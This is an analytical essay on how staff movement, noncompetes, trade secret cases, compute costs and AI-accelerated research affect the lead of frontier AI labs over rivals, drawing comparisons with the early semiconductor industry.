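People have left AI labs to found rivals. Dario and Daniela Amodei quit OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The group included Tom Brown, first author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, so Anthropic began with people who had already trained a frontier model. They left largely because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, especially on safety, which is the kind of departure Klepper and Thompson's theory describes. Anthropic released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023, about two years after it was founded.

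OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left a few months later and started Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in its first large funding round, more than a thousand times what Fairchild's founders got. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines was losing staff, some of them to OpenAI. Two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were among those who returned to OpenAI. In accounts of Fairchild's spin-outs, founders who quarreled with their new company usually started another one. Zoph and Metz instead took their know-how, and whatever they had learned since leaving, back to the parent company.

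The best figures on ordinary job changes come from companies that analyze online career profiles. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported how many recent hires each lab had kept. According to Fortune (2025), "recent" meant hired over the previous two years. The data firm Zeki counts how many researchers and advanced engineers join a lab for each one who leaves, and Fortune (2026) published Zeki's figures in August.

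| Lab | Recent hires kept, SignalFire 2025 | People joining for each one leaving, Zeki |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |

These labs retain people well by the standards of the semiconductor industry. A lab that still has 67 percent of a group of hires after two years has lost about 18 percent of them a year, and one that still has 80 percent has lost about 11 percent a year. Saxenian put turnover in Silicon Valley's small technology firms at close to 60 percent a year in the 1970s. Lower turnover may still spread a great deal of know-how, because one person who helped run a large training project may know most of what mattered in it.

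Zeki's ratio of hires to departures can fall because a lab hires fewer people, even if no more people leave. A lab that hires 1,200 people a year and loses 100 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it cuts hiring to 200 and still loses 100, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. The decline in DeepMind's ratio may be partly due to slower hiring. Estimates also differ between sources. Zeki reports three people joining Meta for each one leaving in 2025, while Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives SignalFire's figure for engineers as two.

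The direction of the moves matters more for the precedent argument. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These ratios don't measure how many people moved, but if the flow is anything like that lopsided, Anthropic has been gaining know-how from its competitors much faster than it has been losing it. In December 2026 an Anthropic model also had the highest score on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Movement between labs keeps them level only if people leave the leader for the followers. Hiring can lengthen a lead when people mostly join the lab that is in front or about to be, as Gordon Teal did when he took his silicon work to Texas Instruments.

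### Noncompetes since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California law on noncompetes is now clearer than it was for Fairchild. Two state statutes took effect in January 2024. One voids noncompetes no matter where or when the employee signed them, and allows employees to sue a company that tries to enforce one. The other makes it unlawful to include a noncompete in an employment contract, and requires courts to read section 16600 broadly, however narrow the restriction. It also required employers to notify current and recent staff in writing by February 14, 2024 that any such terms were void. These notices may have had more effect than the legal change, because workers often obey noncompetes that no court would enforce.

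In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide rule against nearly all noncompetes, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, about two weeks before it was due to take effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rule would have changed little for the San Francisco labs, because California already bans nearly all noncompetes.

Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce noncompetes that are no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some British staff to noncompetes of up to a year and paying them during that time.

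Suppose a rival four months behind DeepMind hires one of its researchers, who first has to sit out for twelve months. By the time the researcher starts, the rival has probably worked out, or read about, most of what was secret when the researcher resigned. If the researcher could start at once, the rival would gain four months of progress it didn't yet have. General skill keeps its value longer. The ability to tell from early signs that a training run is going wrong is still useful a year later, much like an engineer's knowledge of where to look when a batch of transistors failed.

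The available numbers don't allow a clean comparison between Britain and California, because DeepMind's retention and hiring figures cover the whole company, including its many employees in California. DeepMind kept a slightly smaller share of its recent hires than Anthropic, which can't use noncompetes on its California staff. This shows that a lab can keep most of its people without noncompetes, but not that DeepMind's are useless, since fast growth, valuable stock and agreement with the company's aims could all explain why people stay at Anthropic.

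### Two trade secret suits

The AI industry has produced two prominent trade secret cases in California. In the first, Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to take confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026) reports that Lin found xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal secrets, or that the former xAI employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. xAI had mainly pointed out that eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time.

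xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed that too on June 15, this time without permission to amend it. In the account given by Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Gilson had described the same difficulty of proving misuse in the 1990s.

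The second case has gone better for the former employer. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer over information about product design, manufacturing, testing and suppliers. Hundreds of Apple employees had moved to OpenAI by then. OpenAI had also paid an estimated $6.5 billion for io Products, which former Apple executives, including the designer Jony Ive, founded in 2024. OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets, and its lawyers argued that Apple was treating ordinary job interviews as misappropriation.

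At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said an injunction against using Apple's information was "highly likely", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device that might hold its secrets. Apple's lawyer answered that the company was worried about a few people, not all 400 who had left. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed material and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suit. In a filing just before the hearing, it accused a former employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

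Apple's suit is less relevant to AI models than the companies' names suggest, because the information at issue is about consumer devices. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, treats the suit as a warning to companies that enter a neighboring market by recruiting from an established competitor and using the same suppliers. Much of the information exists as drawings, files and supplier lists, which an investigator can look for on a laptop. An investigator can't do the same for a researcher's sense of which training data to mix together or which experiments are a waste of time.

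Courts are also slow compared with the industry. Apple's trial is set for July 19, 2027, about a year after it sued (Mendes 2026, *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*). That is much faster than Motorola's case against Fairchild, but an AI lab that was four months ahead when it sued would probably have lost its lead long before a jury heard the case. An early injunction could still matter, because it can take effect within months. But courts usually limit a trade secret injunction to the length of the head start the secret gave, so one over a training method might not last long.

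### How many months behind

The most careful measurements of gaps between AI developers compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The leading American labs mostly sell closed models, and the best open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies.

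Raschka, an AI researcher and author, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. Lags measured on release day therefore show open-weight models at their closest to closed ones.

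Other measures give different estimates of how far open models lag. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* includes a separate index of hacking skills by a colleague at Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR, which measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human.

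| What the comparison uses | Models that are behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo, at release | 175 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
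| Hacking skills (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai | 6–7 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open-weight models | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open-weight models | 8–10 months |

The last two rows matter because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for questions that are on the internet, but not for questions they have never seen. If followers do more of this than leaders, public tests understate the gap between them, and the true gap in general ability may be nearer to eight months than to three.

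All these comparisons also use release dates, and a lab may have a model for months before releasing it. If the leader holds its model for five months before release and the follower holds its own for one, a gap of three months between releases means the follower was actually seven months behind.

Closed labs have matched each other at about the same speed, at least in one case where the lag is easy to measure. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used "reasoning" model, which had learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Google released an experimental reasoning model 98 days later, and Anthropic released its own after 165 days. GPT-4 took longer to match. After OpenAI released it in March 2023, Anthropic took about a year to release a model that most users considered as good.

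These leads are shorter than most of those in semiconductors, but AI models also improve faster, so a lag of a few months may still leave a large gap in what the models can do. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)), and a leader nine months ahead can handle tasks about 3.1 times as long. AMD was 56 months late with the 386, which put it behind by a factor of about five if chip performance doubled every two years. An AI lab would fall that far behind in 13 months, though task length and chip performance aren't really comparable.

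It is also unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, which would bring them level with closed models within a year if the trends for both continued. *How far behind are open models?* finds instead that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

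### How much of this is mobility?

Researchers move between AI labs, and rivals catch up within months. This doesn't show that the moves are the cause, because labs have at least three other ways to learn from each other.

Published papers are the oldest way know-how has spread among AI labs. In June 2017 eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design, without having hired any of the eight. All of them later left Google, and several founded AI companies, but the idea had already spread by then. Labs now publish much less. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. DeepSeek, however, published its method along with its reasoning model R1, so competitors that had not yet built such a model could read how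 to do it.

Labs also learn from competitors' products. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it kept most of the method secret, but everyone could see that long reasoning worked and was worth paying for. A lab that knows an approach works can put its best people on it instead of spreading them across many ideas. In chips, too, the length of a lead depended a good deal on when rivals became convinced that an idea was worth copying.

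The third way has no good equivalent in semiconductors. A lab can send many questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, which AI researchers call distillation. AMD could buy a 386 and take it apart, but the chip could not help train AMD's engineers or improve its factory. In 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to teach a small Meta model to follow instructions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude on a large scale.

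A lab that only distilled, training its model on answers copied from a leader's model, would stay behind, because those answers teach what the leader's model already does, and only on the kinds of question the follower thought to ask. This may be one reason followers do worse on private tests.

The evidence mostly suggests that departing employees are not the main reason for short gaps behind the leading labs. If they were, labs that exchange staff with the leaders should be closer behind than labs that don't. Fortune noted in January that DeepSeek and Moonshot had made competitive models although they were not competing for the same people as the American labs. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's research staff had never left China to study or work. Yet Moonshot has the smallest open-weight lag in Raschka's recent figures. Amazon can hire in San Francisco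 as easily as anyone, but its Ergo was almost four months further behind at release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, five weeks before Anthropic had a reasoning model for sale. Anthropic had been gaining engineers from OpenAI for years. The month before o1-preview came out, it had also hired John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and an expert in the kind of training that reasoning models use. Anthropic may have wanted to finish other work first, and Amazon may have started late or cared less about open-weight models, so neither case proves much alone. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked with Google's researchers, so some know-how did reach China with people, but years before the methods Moonshot is now matching existed.

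Mobility probably explains the number of frontier labs better than it explains how many months apart they are. Without the departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, would not exist. Engineers' moves had much the same effect on the semiconductor industry in Silicon Valley, where most of the extra job changes were moves into new firms. Papers, products and copied outputs seem to explain the gap in months better, at least for the Chinese labs, because these spread know-how at any distance without anyone having to resign.

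That could change as labs become more secretive. A rival can't test an unreleased model or train on its answers, and there may be no paper to read. If a company keeps its most important methods within its own research for a year, rivals can learn them mainly from the people who know them.

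## Compute, concentration and automated research: where the comparison weakens

How much people can do with a lab's secret methods at a new company also depends on the new company's equipment. Engineers who left Fairchild could start making chips with a few million dollars, but people who leave an AI lab need compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI models), which costs far more. This is one reason to doubt the fifth premise of the precedent argument, that AI labs share the features that kept technical leads short in semiconductors.

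### The price of entry

Fairchild started in 1957 with $1.38 million, roughly $16 million today after adjusting for consumer price inflation. Intel started in 1968 with $2.5 million, or roughly $24 million today.

A lab needs far more than that for a final training run, the long computation that produces the model it releases. The writer Dror Poleg keeps a chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates. The most expensive run on it up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Costs have therefore roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, slightly less than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI had measured from 2016 on. The estimates cover only some models, so the chart may omit a more expensive run.

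Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

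| What the money paid for | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Fairchild, 1957 | $1.38 million | About $16 million |
| Starting Intel, 1968 | $2.5 million | About $24 million |
| A chip factory, 1975 | About $50 million | About $300 million |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | About $0.5 billion |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $5 billion |
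| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly $10 billion |

At its recent rate of spending, Anthropic spends the equivalent of Fairchild's starting capital in under four hours. A chip factory in 1975 is a better comparison for today's training runs, and by then fewer new chip companies were entering the industry.

A new lab wouldn't need as much compute as an established one, because much of an established lab's compute serves customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. But customers also bring in money, while a lab that has just started has to raise the full cost of its compute from investors. Fairchild's sales had passed $20 million by 1960, according to the Computer History Museum, so its buyers were soon paying for its growth. Anthropic is now in a similar position. In the first half of 2026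 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Established labs are also reserving compute years ahead. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to build its own data centers, according to Forlini's (2026) report on its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. On either figure, some of the capacity that a start-up might have rented in a few years is probably already reserved.

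### Knowing how without the means

Suppose a frontier training run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days. Two researchers who ran it leave to start a company that can afford 10,000 of the same chips. Even if they remember every detail, repeating the run would take them 900 days, or about two and a half years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

An AI lab with less compute usually gets a worse model. Fairchild's spin-outs didn't have this problem, because a small company with a furnace and the right recipe could make transistors as good as a large company's, though fewer of them.

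Better methods can make up for some of the difference. Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If the two researchers know a method that needs only a third of the compute, their run takes 300 days instead of 900. But their old employer knows the same method and can use it on ten times as many chips.

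Know-how helps most with experiments. If nine-tenths of a lab's research compute goes on finding out what works, someone who already knows can save a new employer most of that money. Epoch AI similarly argues that competitors in general could repeat the leader's results for a fraction of the original cost. By this reasoning, the failed experiments that a departing AI researcher knows about cost more than those known to any engineer who left Fairchild.

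The saving doesn't last, though, because people who leave a lab know only what worked up to the day they resigned. For its next model, their new company has to run its own experiments or hire someone who left more recently. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, matching a released model would have cost about $500 million, and keeping up with OpenAI's research would have cost about $5 billion a year.

Staff also seem to account for a shrinking share of the cost of developing AI models. Epoch AI found that, for models of GPT-4's generation, research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs and hardware 47 to 67 percent. The largest labs have since increased their spending on compute three- or fourfold a year, and pay has probably not kept up.

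### Money, rent and established rivals

Investors have been willing to pay these prices. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, four times what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. That would have been enough for founders who knew exactly what to do to train a frontier model of that year. But the same sum would have covered Anthropic's compute for less than three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. It pays for one or two serious attempts and leaves little money to correct mistakes.

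Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. His example is Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's count had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it is weak evidence of how much a newly founded lab could raise.

A new lab also doesn't have to buy chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of its compute, until SpaceX bought the company. A lab that rents doesn't have to pay for building a data center before it can start training, but it still has to pay for every hour of the run.

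The high cost of compute doesn't stop know-how from moving between the existing labs, because people who leave one can join a rival that already has compute. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google DeepMind needs no new investors and can use what they know within weeks.

Compute costs change what the movement of staff achieves. In Silicon Valley, the extra job changes mostly added new competitors. If new AI labs can rarely afford to stay at the frontier, departures may keep the existing labs close in capability without adding new competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI when compute for a frontier model cost a small fraction of what it does now.

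### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The dataset doesn't cover every owner, so the exact share is uncertain.

The use of compute is spread differently from its ownership. Epoch AI also estimated how much compute five leading labs were using, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

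| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The lab with the most compute had less than three times as much as the fifth-ranked lab, and compute alone doesn't seem to determine how the labs' models rank. Anthropic was probably third in compute at the end of 2025, yet a year later it had the top model on the index Raschka uses.

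The gap between these five and a newcomer is much larger. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. A start-up with the compute OpenAI had in 2023 would have had 6 percent of what OpenAI had in 2025. It could still have built a good model by older standards, because a million H100s are enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and it would have had about a tenth of that number. A lack of compute is therefore a much greater obstacle to reaching the frontier than to entering the AI industry.

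Renting chips from so few owners is also risky because several of them compete with the labs that rent from them. Google rents chips to other labs and also owns DeepMind. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google and also runs its own AI lab. So far, these companies have evidently valued the rental income more than the advantage they could gain by refusing to rent to competitors. Early chip start-ups, by contrast, could buy their furnaces from suppliers that didn't make chips.

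For now, newcomers can still find computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, but expects they may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, a newcomer could get a large cluster only by outbidding them or waiting for someone to build more.

### What became of the chip factories

The chip industry's later period, when costs were high and few companies could compete, may be a closer precedent for AI than the years of Fairchild's spin-outs. By the early 2020s a new plant could cost more than $10 billion, and only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel made the most advanced logic chips. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and now pays others to make its chips.

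Fewer and fewer companies could pay for the next step in the technology, although even those that dropped out knew what it was. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) describes how the industry worked for decades to keep up the rate of improvement that Gordon Moore had projected in 1965, mainly by making the same type of transistor smaller.

Macher, Mowery and Di Minin explain in *Semiconductors* why so many companies stopped making their own chips. A plant costs about the same to build whether or not it is busy. Suppose one costs $3 billion and lasts five years, so its owner must recover $600 million a year. That comes to $60 a chip if the plant makes 10 million chips a year, but only $6 if it makes 100 million. Few companies could sell enough of their own products to fill a plant, and products went out of date too quickly for them to be sure of filling it the next year. A foundry, which makes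 chips to other companies' designs, can combine many customers' orders.

Once foundries existed, a new chip company no longer needed its own plant. Hundreds of "fabless" firms, which design and sell chips but don't make them, have entered the industry since 1980. A count for 2002 included 640 of them, 475 of them American, but missed at least 300 smaller ones. Fabless firms' share of industry revenue grew from just under 4 percent in 1994 to more than 15 percent in 2004.

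Throughout this period, California's courts refused to enforce most noncompetes and engineers kept leaving to start companies, but the number of leading manufacturers still fell. The founders went into design, where entry was cheaper. Manufacturing know-how also kept spreading, partly because established companies gave foundries their process technology in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips. But an experienced person leaving a leading firm was no longer enough to start a leading manufacturer. Morris Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and he still needed money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips to found TSMC in 1987.

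Money wasn't enough either. Intel fell behind TSMC in manufacturing in the late 2010s even though it could afford new plants. So few companies were left at the leading edge that no other company could close the gap for it.

Like the design firms, AI labs that rent compute use expensive plants that someone else owns. But a design firm pays only for the chips it orders, and a small order gets the same quality of transistor as a large one. A lab has to pay for a whole training run, and a smaller run generally produces a weaker model. Frontier labs are therefore more like the few remaining manufacturers, and the companies that build products on the labs' models are more like the design firms. If this comparison holds, people will continue to leave the labs and found companies, but most of those companies will be the labs' customers.

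Open-weight models are the main difference between AI labs and the semiconductor spin-outs. Anyone can download a model a few months behind the best and build on it, so a new lab can skip much of the early expense. Nobody gave chip start-ups a modern plant for free. A new lab still needs compute to surpass the model it downloaded.

### When AI does the research

Semiconductor know-how spread with people because people did the work. If AI systems do more of a lab's research, someone who leaves may take less of what made the lab good.

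The fullest outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores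 were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

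The effect on individual researchers would have to be larger than a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally:

progress in methods = √(research labor × compute for experiments).

With the same compute, labs would need four times the labor to double progress in methods and nine times to triple it. That progress must more than double for overall progress to double, because training compute is still growing at its old rate. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for all this, Cotra estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Both figures are uncertain because Cotra's comes from a very simple model and the staff's comes from people judging their own speed.

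Suppose a lab's AI tools make its researchers ten times as productive, as estimated, and one of them moves to a lab where the tools make people only five times as productive. That researcher would get half as much done with the same skills, because they would no longer have access to their old employer's best model.

But AI may also make a departing researcher more useful to a rival. Much of the know-how in early chip making lay in carrying out an idea, which could take years. If a rival's AI agents can turn a remembered method into working code within days, one sentence from a new colleague may be more useful than it used to be. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. People still make the main decisions in that work, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. It isn't clear which effect is larger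 now, but departing researchers should matter less as the lab's own systems take over more of the decisions.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR acknowledges that the removals force readers to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

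If Anthropic's explanation is right, it is also evidence about know-how. Even without any code, a rival would benefit from knowing what is holding the leader back and what the leader expects to work next. A senior researcher could remember this and take it to a new job.

Outsiders also learn about such progress late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Rivals that rely on public information may be just as slow to learn what has become possible.

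### The same lag at twice the pace

A lag of a few months gives the leader a larger advantage when everyone improves faster. The performance ratio depends on the lag divided by the doubling time. If progress is twice as fast, the doubling time halves, which doubles the exponent and squares the ratio:

2^(lag ÷ (doubling time ÷ 2)) = (2^(lag ÷ doubling time))².

The table applies this to two of the gaps between open-weight and closed models, 4.4 and 9 months. It starts from Mozilla's estimate that the length of task a closed model can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The faster rates are METR's low, central and high figures for Anthropic.

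| Pace of progress | Leader's advantage with a lag of 4.4 months | Leader's advantage with a lag of nine months |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Twice as fast | 3.0 times | 9.7 times |
| Three times as fast | 5.3 times | 30 times |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because METR measured scores on an index, not the length of tasks, and the 5.5-month doubling time may already include some of the acceleration. But a history of short lags is less reassuring when progress speeds up. A nine-month lead that once let a lab's models handle tasks three times as long as rivals' models could manage might let them handle tasks ten times as long.

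### Whether followers keep up

The table assumes a constant lag, which requires followers to speed up when the leader does. Suppose a lab that is four months ahead doubles its pace and its rival doesn't. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from four months of progress at that rate to sixteen.

If the rival instead goes through the same acceleration four months later, the lag stays at four months, but the leader's advantage is still squared. The rival would have to halve the lag to keep the advantage at its old size. In the model of leaks between a leader and a follower, doubling the speed of both labs' own research also doubles the gap at which they settle, unless know-how leaks twice as fast too.

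AI could shorten some parts of the lag between a leading lab and its rivals. Suppose a rival needs two months to become convinced that a new method works and two more to reproduce it. If AI tools halve the reproduction time, the lag falls from four months to three. To cut it to two, the rival would also have to become convinced a month sooner, and greater secrecy makes that harder. Hiring someone from the leading lab is one of the few ways to do that.

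A leading AI lab that sells access to a model capable of research lets its competitors buy help with their own research. This knowledge spillover doesn't require anyone to change jobs, and early chip makers could not have provided it on anything like the same scale.

The leader may still keep the best tools for itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and run their models with far more compute than outsiders do. If a lab uses each new model internally for five months before releasing it, a rival that has to buy it does its research with tools that are five months old. Rivals with strong models of their own are better off, but these are again the few labs that already have a great deal of compute.

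Even identical tools wouldn't make up for a shortage of compute. In Cotra's simple model, a lab with the same research labor as the leader but a quarter of its compute for experiments improves its methods at half the leader's rate. On the December 2025 figures, SpaceXAI would have progressed at about 60 percent of OpenAI's rate if both labs had devoted the same share of their compute to experiments. It could catch up by hiring people who already knew which experiments to skip, but it would have to keep hiring them because OpenAI would keep running new experiments.
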